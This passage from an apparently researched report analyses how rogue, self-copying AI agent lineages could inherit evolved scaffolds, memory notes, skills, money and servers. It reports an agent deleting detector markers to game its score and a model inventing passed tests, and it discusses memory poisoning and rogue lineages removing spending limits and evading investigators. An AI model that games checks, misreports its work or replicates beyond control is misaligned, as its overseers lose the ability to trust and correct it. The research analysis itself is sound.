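Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it has. An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10. One that solves 30 percent and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be picked. In this respect the rule is the reverse of natural selection, in which a variant becomes more common by leaving many offspring. The archive also never deletes a working agent, so no variant dies out.

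After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in open-source Python projects. This was close to the best open-source agent that people had designed by April 2025. The second test, Polyglot, covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
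|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks. On the full test, the best agent solved 30.7 percent and the starting agent 14.2 percent.

Removing the archive did the most damage, because a single bad change then handicapped every later generation. The best agent's ancestry shows how an archive can help. At rounds 4 and 56, a child scored below its parent, but the line recovered to beat all earlier agents. Self-modification added about 10 points on each test, but this is less certain because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, with three runs averaging 40.7 percent and a standard deviation of 2.3. The full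 system also used more computing. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-modification and without an archive cost about $10,000 each.

A rogue lineage would not have such an archive automatically. Old versions of a scaffold take up little space, so an agent could store hundreds of them. But some agent would still have to notice that a change had failed and go back to an earlier version.

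Changes to code often fail. Only 51.3 percent of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent in both the version without an archive and the version without self-modification. A child that can't edit code is like an embryo with a lethal mutation. The higher rate in the full system suggests that descendants inherited some skill at modifying themselves, which would matter more for later evolution than a higher test score. Liu and colleagues warn that a series of better agents does not alone show that the ability to produce improvements has grown, and the two rates come from too few runs to settle whether it did.

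One inherited change also made later changes more precise. The starting agent's editing tool could only overwrite a whole file. A descendant replaced it with a tool that swaps one exact passage for another, and makes no change if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. Later agents on that branch could change one line of their own code without writing out the rest of the file.

### A descendant that gamed its test

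Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the record of a task became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers' code added special markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2.0. Over 150 rounds, one branch reached 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting invented results from the output. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector missed the results the model was still inventing.

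The checking code was hidden from the agents during this run. Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code. In the main experiments, the model that proposed improvements could see each task's private tests, but the researchers inspected the code changes and found no answers copied into them.

The agent could cheat because the markers were in code it was free to rewrite. If a rogue agent kept a spending limit or an error check in its scaffold, a descendant could delete it in the same way. All later copies of that descendant would inherit the deletion, and choosing parents by score alone would favor them.

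### GEPA

Promptbreeder's basic method changes a prompt without using information about why it failed. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides that information by running a prompt on a few questions and showing a model the full record, including the reasoning, tool results and any error messages. The model then rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same questions, GEPA adds it to the pool of possible parents and tests it on a larger set.

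In one case, GEPA expanded a one-line instruction to produce a search query into a page of detailed advice, such as to look for facts that the first search had missed. Its changes are therefore directed, unlike most genetic mutations, and a descendant's prompt can accumulate lessons from many ancestors' failures.

To pick a parent, the program finds the best-scoring prompts for each test question. It discards any prompt that another equals or beats on every question, then picks one of the rest at random, with odds proportional to the number of questions on which it scores best. A prompt that is mediocre overall but solves a few hard questions can therefore still reproduce. On four tasks with the model Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3 percent. Always picking the prompt with the best overall score gave 54.9 percent, and picking from the top four gave 54.0. The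 Darwin Gödel Machine also did worse when only the best agent could reproduce, so keeping varied parents probably helps beyond this one system.

GEPA also did better than training the weights in most of the comparisons. Over six tasks, reinforcement learning with 24,000 attempts per task raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2 to 48.9 percent. GEPA reached 54.9 percent with an average of 3,936 attempts, most of them used to test prompts rather than to find changes. Reinforcement learning did better only on a set of competition mathematics problems. For an agent with little money, changing the prompt may be a cheaper way to acquire a narrow skill than any kind of training.

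Some agents use several prompts, each for a different step. GEPA can combine two lineages of such agents by taking each prompt from the lineage that has improved it. This keeps every prompt whole, which avoids the blending that model merging can cause. Combining lineages raised the average score for GPT-4.1 Mini from 65.2 to 66.4 percent but lowered it for Qwen3-8B from 54.9 to 52.4 percent. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that it works best after the lineages have had time to develop different strengths.

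A further test reversed the goal and evolved an instruction that lowered scores. This instruction kept the original task but added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. With it, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76 to 10 percent. A few harmless-looking sentences can therefore greatly change behavior, and an agent would pass them on as faithfully as the rest of the prompt.

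### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. For example, one agent might solve 50 percent of tasks while its children average 30 percent, and another might solve 40 percent while its children average 45. Farmers face the same problem when choosing a breeding bull, and they judge it by its daughters' milk yields.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to programming agents. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), its name refers to the biologist Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, the program picks a parent by first pooling the successes and failures of each agent's whole clade. It then draws a plausible success rate for each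 agent at random from the range those results allow, and picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is explored further. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew every clade's true potential could do as well as Schmidhuber's original machine.

This measure depends on inheritance. If children did not resemble their parents, a clade's past results would say little about its next member.

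Systems from 2026 make more of the improvement process heritable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions that o1 used to propose improvements, and agents could not change them. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts this step in the code that agents can edit, so a descendant can inherit a different way of looking for improvements. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this change with gains in several fields besides programming.

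*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience, whereas branches of the Darwin Gödel Machine's family tree develop separately. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a comparison in which the fifth-best agent from *Group-Evolving Agents* scored 58.3 percent and the best from the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7 percent. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that horizontal transfer can spread useful changes through a whole population.

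Another recent system, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. If a rogue agent did this and saved the new tools, its copies would start with them, which would be Lamarckian inheritance through code. Otherwise, the improvement would end with the task.

### Evolved scaffolds on a different model

Unlike an adapter, a prompt or program will run with almost any capable model, so a lineage that switches models can keep its scaffold. Several of these experiments tested whether the scaffold remains useful after such a switch:

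| Model used in evolution | New model | Test | Ordinary scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | ARC | 23.0 | 37.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | ARC | 39.3 | 48.3 |
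| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 Mini | Six tasks (GEPA) | 53.0 | 62.0 |

The first four rows come from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The ARC rows come from Meta Agent Search and compare the best handmade agent with the best of three evolved ones.

The evolved scaffold scored higher in every row, but on Polyglot it raised the two Claude models' scores by little more than 1 point, whereas it had raised o3-mini's own score by 16.5. Zhang and colleagues count these gains as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. A simpler reading is that most of the changes made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models did not have, since they already solved about a third of the tasks with the starting scaffold.

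The averages can also hide large differences between tasks. Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score about three-quarters as much as prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But half of that gain came from one of the six tasks, which involved combining facts from several documents. On one set of mathematics problems, the score rose by only 1 point.

A new model can also change which variant is best. Hu and colleagues moved three evolved agents from GPT-3.5 to other models. With Claude Sonnet, the agent that had scored highest of the three on GPT-3.5 scored 38.7 percent, slightly below the best handmade agent, while the one that had come third scored 48.3 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging its own answers and needed elaborate feedback, while stronger models did better with simple feedback and more rounds of revision. So if a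 rogue lineage changed its model, copying would preserve the differences between its scaffolds, but selection might start to favor different ones.

Better models may also make some inherited improvements unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models need simpler scaffolds for existing programming tests, but they expect components such as advanced tools and external memory to remain useful for harder work.

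### AgentGA and the control without inheritance

*AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) is the clearest attempt to measure the effect of inheritance itself. Its agents wrote programs for 16 past competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make predictions from data. The model and scaffold stayed fixed, but a child inherited a copy of its parent's working folder, with the code, notes, results and version history.

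The system runs three lines side by side. In each round, it starts a new agent in each line, usually with the folder of one or two parents, and gives it a task such as refining the parent's program or combining two programs. The child replaces its line's current best agent only if it scores higher. A run ends after 20 rounds, or after three rounds in a row without improvement in the best score.

The folder a child receives does not include the one its parent received, so a grandparent's work reaches the child only if the parent made it part of its own work. All the inheriting agents that ran looked at what they had inherited, and 92 percent accessed the parent's program code. The typical folder grew from 105 to 308 text files over a run, but agents used it only slightly more often.

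The measure of success, "exceeds % of human", is the share of teams on the competition's leaderboard that the program beat or tied, calculated from its rank. Finishing 289th out of 1,000 gives 71.1 percent. The control was the same system with every agent starting from an empty folder:

| Version | Average over 16 competitions (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 61.20 |
| Fresh agents, nothing inherited, same stopping rule | 65.76 |
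| Fresh agents, nothing inherited, all 20 rounds | 67.25 |
| Fresh agents with inherited folders | 71.13 |

Inheritance added 5.37 points under the same stopping rule, but the 95 percent confidence interval, −0.80 to 12.29, includes zero. The version with inheritance ranked higher in 11 competitions, lower in four and tied in one. If inheritance made no difference, a result at least this favorable would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. A test of the whole ordering, from one agent to fresh agents to inheriting agents, gave a much clearer result, but it does not isolate the effect of inheritance.

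The gap also shrinks to 3.88 points if the control runs for all 20 rounds, which makes the benefit less certain. The inheriting version cost about $155 in model fees, compared with about $74 for the 20-round control, even though the control tested more programs. Some of the difference could therefore come from the extra work that each inheriting agent did.

Inheritance had a much larger effect on the score that the system used to choose between agents. The best score so far improved in 75.0 percent of rounds with inheritance and 15.5 percent of rounds without it. Children with an inherited folder beat the current best agent in 70.7 percent of contests, compared with 17.8 percent for children without one. This comparison favors children with a folder, because they begin by rerunning their parent's best program and need only a small gain to win.

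Gains on the internal test did not always carry over to the competition. In one contest, a lineage improved by 10.0 percent on the internal test while its leaderboard result fell from 31.5 to 26.0. The internal test used randomly chosen past data, but the competition required predictions about a later period. Tan and colleagues accept that their results do not isolate the causal effect of inheritance.

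The single agent was allowed to run 180 experiments but typically stopped after about 22, often on the grounds that further work would not help. A succession of new agents with short tasks kept the search going. A rogue lineage might also benefit from replacing its agents regularly, even if each replacement inherited little.

### What people supplied

In all these systems, people decided what could evolve and kept the rest fixed:

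| System | What descendants could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Task prompts and mutation prompts | The model, the contest between members, the questions |
| Meta Agent Search | The new agent's program | The meta agent, the archive, the questions |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The models, the archive, the choice of parents, the tests |
| GEPA | Prompts | The model, the program around the prompts, the feedback, the questions |
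| AgentGA | Solutions and notes | The model, the scaffold, the contest between agents, the internal test |

People also paid for the computing in these experiments. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents ran in closed environments with strict time limits. A separate program selected which agents reproduced, so an agent did not have to find a server, earn money or start its own copy. The experiments showed that prompts and code can carry useful changes through many generations, but did not measure whether such changes would make an agent reproduce faster.

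A scaffold that scores higher on tests can earn less profit, because better scaffolds often cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues found that their higher-scoring agents cost more than the starting agent, though cost did not always rise with score. El and colleagues found that automatically designed agents cost more per question than handmade ones. Suppose a rogue agent earns $10 for each job it completes correctly. With a simple scaffold, it succeeds half the time and spends $2 per attempt, for an average profit of $3. With an evolved scaffold, it succeeds 70 percent of the time but spends $5 per attempt, so its average profit falls to $2. The evolved scaffold would score higher on a programming test but leave the agent less money for renting servers.

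## Inherited memory files and skill libraries

An agent can add to its memory file after every job, so a lineage's notes can change much faster than its weights. A copy that receives the notes starts with the lessons its ancestors recorded, and it can add its own before it makes further copies.

### How experience becomes an inherited note

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a system with a typical cycle. For agent C, it would work like this:

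1. C gets a job. A search program finds the stored notes that most resemble it and adds them to C's prompt.
2. C does the job, but the client doesn't pay.
3. A model reads the record of the job and judges whether it went well.
4. The model writes a few notes, each with a title, a one-sentence summary and a lesson, such as to ask new clients for a deposit.
5. The program adds the notes to the store.

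If C gives the store to a copy, the copy can ask its first client for a deposit without having lost money itself. A skill library works the same way, but stores procedures instead of lessons.

Change can enter at several points:

| Step | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Judging | The model mistakes a failed job for a success and draws the wrong lesson |
| Writing | The lesson is too broad, such as never to work for new clients |
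| Summarizing | A shorter version leaves out the size of the deposit |
| Retrieval | The search misses the note, so C doesn't ask for a deposit |
| Revision | C corrects the note after using it |
| Deletion | C removes the note to save space |

When an agent's search fails to find a note, the agent acts differently, but its copies still inherit the note because it is still in the file. Changes from the other steps reach every later copy of the store, and some of them are corrections. In *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), agents revise the notes they used once each task is over, which fixed some notes that were outdated or too general.

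Passing on lessons that C learned on the job is Lamarckian inheritance, but not everything an agent learns has to be heritable. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a version of Continual Harness in which a local note belongs to one session, and later sessions can read only the notes that the agent has asked to make global.

Notes can also pass horizontally, from one lineage to another. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives agents a shared memory, with tools to search it, save lessons for future agents, correct existing notes and rate how useful they were. An agent that adopts another lineage's note gets the whole note, whereas merging two models can blend their traits.

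### Voyager's skill library

The best-known early skill library belonged to Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the computer game Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote a short program for each task. Voyager saved the programs that worked, and later programs could call them. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that the skills are separate, so learning a new one does not interfere with the old ones. Fine-tuning, in contrast, often weakens earlier traits.

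Another agent, AutoGPT, also did better on new tasks when given Voyager's skill library. Both agents used GPT-4, so the test showed that a library can be useful in a different scaffold, but not that it would help a different model.

### How much stored notes help

In most tests of memory, one agent builds up its own memory store. The results still apply to inheritance, because the weights stay fixed and each task starts a new session. An agent starting its hundredth task has the same weights and stored memories as a new copy that has just received the store.

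The table shows results from ReasoningBank and from ACE, the system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Agentic Context Engineering*. The models are all more than a year old.

| System and task | Model | Success without notes (%) | Success with notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, using websites | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| ReasoningBank, using websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 |
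| ReasoningBank, using websites | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| ReasoningBank, fixing software | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| ACE, using simulated apps | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 59.4 |
| ACE, labeling financial documents | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 67.3 |

The notes made performance worse in the last row, where the system was never given the correct answers. When it was given them, the notes raised the score on the same task to 76.7 percent. ACE did not need the answers in the simulated apps, because the agent could see whether its code had run successfully, and it reached 57.2 percent without them.

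ReasoningBank worked despite fairly poor feedback. On shopping websites, the model that judged the agent's work was right only 72.7 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were right 70 to 90 percent of the time, and the agent's success rate was similar throughout that range. Notes on failures were also useful. The agent succeeded in 39.0 percent of shopping tasks without notes, 46.5 percent with notes on its successes, and 49.7 percent with notes on both successes and failures.

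A rogue agent would get clear feedback on whether a client paid, but much less on whether a habit made its lineage grow faster, so its notes on which habits speed growth would more often be wrong.

### Starting with an earlier agent's notes

In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested inheritance more directly. They had Gemini models play two Pokémon games. At intervals, the model read the record of its recent play, looked for failures and edited its own prompt, notes, skills and helper agents. In some runs, the agent started a new game with everything written during an earlier run.

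In Pokémon Red, agents that inherited this material and kept revising it needed fewer button presses to reach each milestone than agents that started from nothing. In Pokémon Emerald, inheritance made less difference. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the test:

| Starting point | Milestones reached (%) | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no revision | 98 | $215 |
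| Nothing, with revision during the game | 100 | $130 |
| An earlier run's material | 96–100 | $110–$140 |

Most of the savings in Emerald therefore came from what the agent wrote during the game. The weakest model, Flash-Lite, did worse with the system, reaching 3 to 13 percent of the milestones, compared with 20 percent without it. Small models can still benefit from inherited notes, as they did in the replication test by Zhou and Freeman. A weak model may find it easier to learn from notes on a short setup procedure that every generation repeats than from notes on a long game.

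An agent can also write down bad advice. In an earlier Pokémon project that Karten and colleagues describe, an agent wrote a tool for choosing a destination from a menu. It then added to its permanent notes, "I must use the fly_menu_navigator tool as intended and trust its output." But it called the tool in the wrong format and spent 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours, stuck in the same area. A copy made during that time would have inherited the tool and the instruction to trust it.

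### Skills written by people and by agents

Many current agents store skills in a common format, a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes programs or reference material. The agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and it opens the rest if the skill looks useful.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested whether such skills help on 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent over 18 combinations of model and scaffold. In three of these combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills. The table shows the change from having no skills:

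| Model | Skills written by people (points) | Skills written by the agent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Li and colleagues found three causes for the poor results. The agents sometimes did not open the skills they had written, spent effort on writing them instead of on the task, or followed confidently wrong advice. However, the agents wrote these skills before they attempted the task, so the skills contained only what the model already believed and nothing learned from experience.

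Agents do much better if they can test and revise their skills. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, used 83 SkillsBench tasks and a newer model, GPT-6 Luna:

| Skills | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Written by the agent before the task | 42.9 |
| Written by people | 56.4 |
| Written by an agent, then tested and revised | 55.9 |
| The same, with an improved method of revision | 60.7 |

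The method for revising skills was itself a skill, and an agent improved it by trying it on several tasks. For example, an agent using the improved version accepted a correction only if a test run showed progress on the original failure. A lineage could inherit such a skill and become better at writing all its other skills. Improving the method used about as many tokens as revising eleven ordinary skills, but a lineage could make up for this by reusing the method often.

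Tao and colleagues relied on programs that scored every attempt and kept the scoring out of the agent's reach. A rogue agent could write similar tests for programming work, but it would have more trouble testing a skill such as persuading clients to pay more.

### Exact copies and repeated rewriting

Copying a memory file preserves every character, but agents often rewrite their notes to keep them short. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example from an older system that had a model rewrite all its notes after each task. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent would have scored without notes.

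When an agent rewrites its memory file, it can lose almost all of its notes, a failure called context collapse. Copies made just before such a rewrite would inherit the full notes, while copies made just after would inherit almost nothing. A single rewrite could therefore create a large heritable difference between copies of the same agent.

ACE stores the notes as separate numbered items to avoid rewriting them all. A model proposes new items or corrections, and an ordinary program inserts them without changing the rest. Each item has counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. An agent can use the same method to combine the notes of two lineages by putting items from both into one list.

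Rewriting can also change notes gradually. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text, passed its output to a new session of the same model, and repeated this for 50 steps. They told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step, they measured the text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or abusive language).

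Texts that started out different often became more alike. The researchers call the point toward which they move an attractor, and estimate it by fitting a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

Here I is a constant and s is the slope. If I is 90 and s is 0.1 for text length in words, a text of 100 words would stay at 100 and one of 500 would shrink to 140, so a difference of 400 words would become one of 40. The slope means the same as the one used earlier to estimate heritability, but covers 50 generations instead of one.

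Attractors were stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. The distribution of these properties after many steps often differed from the distribution after one step, so testing a single rewrite may not show what a lineage's notes will eventually become.

These measurements concern style, and a note could lose its style but keep its facts. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may rephrase more accurately. Still, if agents with the same model repeatedly rewrote their notes, the notes would probably become more alike, leaving less variation for selection to act on.

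### Strategies handed down between generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) followed written strategies through ten generations of agents. Each generation had 12 agents running the same model, which took turns giving resources to one another. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The group gained most if everyone gave generously, but each agent could gain by keeping its own resources.

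After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote its own strategy in one sentence. Over the generations, cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, declined among GPT-4o agents, and changed little on average among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents.

How much the first generation gave also mattered. In the three Claude runs where cooperation rose sharply, the first agents had given away an average of 50 to 54 percent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two runs. Biologists call such lasting influence from a population's first members a founder effect.

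Cooperation may have risen because Claude tended to make strategies more generous when it rewrote them, rather than because of selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out this explanation. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a comparison group in which they choose at random which agents reproduce.

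Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included such a group in an experiment on inherited prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the prompt for each new agent, and over 25 rounds the agents' accuracy at arithmetic rose from 38 to 67 percent without selection. The increase was not statistically significant over ten runs. But if rewriting alone can improve a trait by close to this amount, researchers who don't use a comparison group could easily attribute the improvement to selection.

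### Unsafe, poisoned and private memories

An agent can become less safe as its notes accumulate, even though its weights still contain all their safety training. C might note that clients gave it better ratings when it skipped a security check and finished sooner. Even if the note is accurate, C's copies could learn from it to skip security checks. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) provided the first experimental evidence that agents develop unsafe behavior from accumulated experience.

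Other people can also plant harmful notes. An agent that reads hidden instructions on a web page may misbehave for the rest of the session. If it saves them as a note or skill, they can affect later sessions and every copy that receives the store. Lin and colleagues call this Lamarckian propagation. They tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent framework that updates its own memory and skills. All 40 persisted, and the framework's security scanner had a block rate of only 2.5 percent. Some later agents will never retrieve a planted note, though, and others may refuse to follow it.

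Copying a store also spreads any private information in it. If C's notes include passwords or a client's medical details, a hundred copies will have them too, and any of those copies could reveal them.

Harmful notes are easier to remove than harmful training, but deleting a note from C's store does not delete it from the copies that C has already made. Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records that include memory states, which could help investigators find those copies, though a rogue agent would have little reason to keep such records.

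### Notes written by a different model

A lineage that changes its model can keep its notes, just as it can keep its scaffold. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent that records its attempts to improve its own scaffold and keeps that record when its model changes. The new model can read what the old one tried and add its own attempts.

It is less certain that the notes will be equally useful. In SkillsBench, the same skills helped all 18 combinations of model and scaffold, but the gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had the lowest success rate without skills, gained the least. The gain also depended on the scaffold, with skills raising Claude Opus 4.7's success rate by 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 points in OpenHands.

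People wrote those skills for general use. Notes that a model writes for itself might depend more on its own habits, for example by warning against mistakes that another model would never make. ACE and Skill∞ also improved several models' results, but each model apparently worked with notes or skills made specifically for it. A direct test would give one model's finished store to a second model and compare the second model's results with those it gets using its own store.

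### Stores too large to read

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If C does ten jobs a day and writes three 60-token notes after each, its store grows by 1,800 tokens a day and would fill a 200,000-token window in 111 days. C could have trouble using its notes sooner than that. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites a study by Paulsen, which found that 18 models could effectively use much less text than their advertised limits.

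Reading a long store for every job also costs money, though less than its length suggests, because a server can save and reuse its intermediate results for text it has already processed. When Zhang and colleagues used this feature with GPT-5.1, it cut the cost of ACE's input by 82.6 percent.

Once a store is too large to read in full, the agent has to search it, and it may choose badly. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on SkillsBench with a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, and again when the researchers added irrelevant ones, even though the right skills were still available. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites similar evidence that large libraries can fail because agents select the wrong skills, as well as because there is too much text. Li and colleagues found that sets of at most three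 skill modules worked better than larger ones, even without a search.

In a large store, many inherited notes would therefore have no effect on behavior. C's warning about a client who never pays could pass through twenty generations unchanged without any agent retrieving it. It might affect behavior again if that client offered a descendant a job.

An agent can limit the problem by deleting notes, but it may delete the wrong ones. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a program that tests each proposed change to the store and rejects it if tasks that used to succeed now fail. An agent could instead use ACE's counters to delete the items it had rarely found helpful, which would take less computation than running tests. This would tend to preserve notes about common problems, but it might delete a warning about a rare disaster before any copy needed it.

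## Inherited money, accounts and computing resources

A memory file can contain good advice on earning money, but a copy can't use the advice without a machine to run on and a way to pay for that machine. Agent C may give its copies both. These resources are not part of the copied files, but they can affect how many copies the next generation makes. Biologists have studied a similar inheritance of resources in animals and plants since the 1980s.

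### Ecological inheritance

When beavers dam a stream, they create a lake that may outlast them. Their young inherit the lake as well as their parents' genes. Biologists call it niche construction when organisms alter their surroundings. In *Ecological Inheritance and Cultural Inheritance*, Odling-Smee and Laland (2012) say that organisms leave an ecological inheritance when they change the selective environment of their descendants, meaning the conditions that determine which traits help the descendants survive and reproduce.

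Some niche construction leaves nothing for offspring to inherit. *Niche Construction* (Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, 1996) contrasts spiders with cuckoos. Each spider builds its own web and inherits only the genes for building one. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, so the chick receives a place to grow up as well as its genes. An agent that hands a running server to its copy is like the cuckoo. If the agent rents a server and lets the lease end, its copy has to find its own, as each spider has to build its own web.

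Genes pass once, from parents to offspring, but an ecological inheritance can come from many organisms, including non-relatives, at any time in life. Similarly, a copy of an agent receives its files at the start but could receive money later, including from agents in other lineages.

The legacy can also be harmful. If C cheats its clients on a job site, the site may introduce stricter checks that affect both C's copies and unrelated agents. In *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction*, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2005) call organisms that share a habitat "ecological relatives" and count what they leave one another as ecological inheritance. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that the concept combines several very different effects. Odling-Smee and Laland later accepted that ecological inheritance does not meet all the usual conditions for a biological inheritance system,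 partly because it need not copy anything accurately.

An altered environment may even partly substitute for reproduction. In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) simulated two types of unit that have no parents and are instead produced at random by the environment. Each unit makes its surroundings more likely to produce its own type. Although all the units periodically died out, the type that altered its surroundings more could still become more common. By analogy, if investigators deleted every rogue agent from a group of machines but left software that suited one kind of agent, the next agent to settle there might be of the same kind.

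### Provisioning and the extended phenotype

Parents also feed their offspring directly. Odling-Smee and Laland class egg yolk as internal inheritance because it comes from the mother's body. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* counts such feeding as building the environment in which offspring develop, and distinguishes this from changing the selection pressures they face.

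A copy's starting funds are like the yolk in an egg, because the copy uses them up as it gets established. A job site that has become stricter is more like the lake behind a beaver dam, because it changes which traits are useful. The boundary between the two is not sharp, since Odling-Smee and Laland count inherited money and houses as ecological inheritance, and a rented server could fit either description.

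Richard Dawkins's extended phenotype is a narrower idea than niche construction. It covers effects of an organism's genes outside its body, such as a beaver's dam, that help those same genes spread. Niche construction also includes by-products and the results of learning. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) point out in *An introduction to niche construction theory* that a dam also changes selection on other traits, such as social behavior and vulnerability to disease, and can do so after its builders have died.

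If C rents extra servers because of its 30 percent rule, and the servers let it make more copies of the rule, they are like an extended phenotype of the rule. Servers that C has only because a client happened to overpay are not, though C's copies can still inherit them.

### How resources differ from files

An agent must divide most of its resources among its copies or share them, and the copies can lose each kind in a different way:

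| Resource | What happens when an agent makes copies | How the copies can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Parent and copies divide it | They spend it |
| Rented machines | Parent and copies divide them | They stop paying |
| Machines used without permission | Parent and copies divide them | The owner discovers them |
| Access to an account | All can share it | The provider revokes it for everyone |
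| Data | Each copy gets all of it | It goes out of date |
| Contacts with people or other agents | All get the names but share the goodwill | One copy behaves badly |

An agent can pass on a complete note in its memory file to every copy, but it has to divide its money among them, so inherited money shrinks quickly. If an agent with $10,000 makes four copies and splits the money equally between itself and them, each has $2,000. If the copies do the same without earning anything, the next three generations start with $400, $80 and $16.

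A copy that runs on rented machines has to keep paying for them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent can support itself only if its expected revenue covers all its operating costs, including servers, use of the model and failed attempts. Suppose a copy earns $100 a month and has costs of $150. If it starts with $400 it lasts eight months, and if it starts with $100 it lasts two. If it earned $200 a month, it could keep going with either amount. Starting funds therefore matter most to copies that can't yet cover their own costs.

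Qu and colleagues also describe different ways for the copies to hold money. If each copy has its own wallet, some can become richer than others. If all copies share one wallet, anyone who controls it can stop the whole group by withdrawing the funds. A shared wallet would also weaken selection, because thrifty copies would pay for wasteful ones. In a third arrangement, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of any surplus into a shared one.

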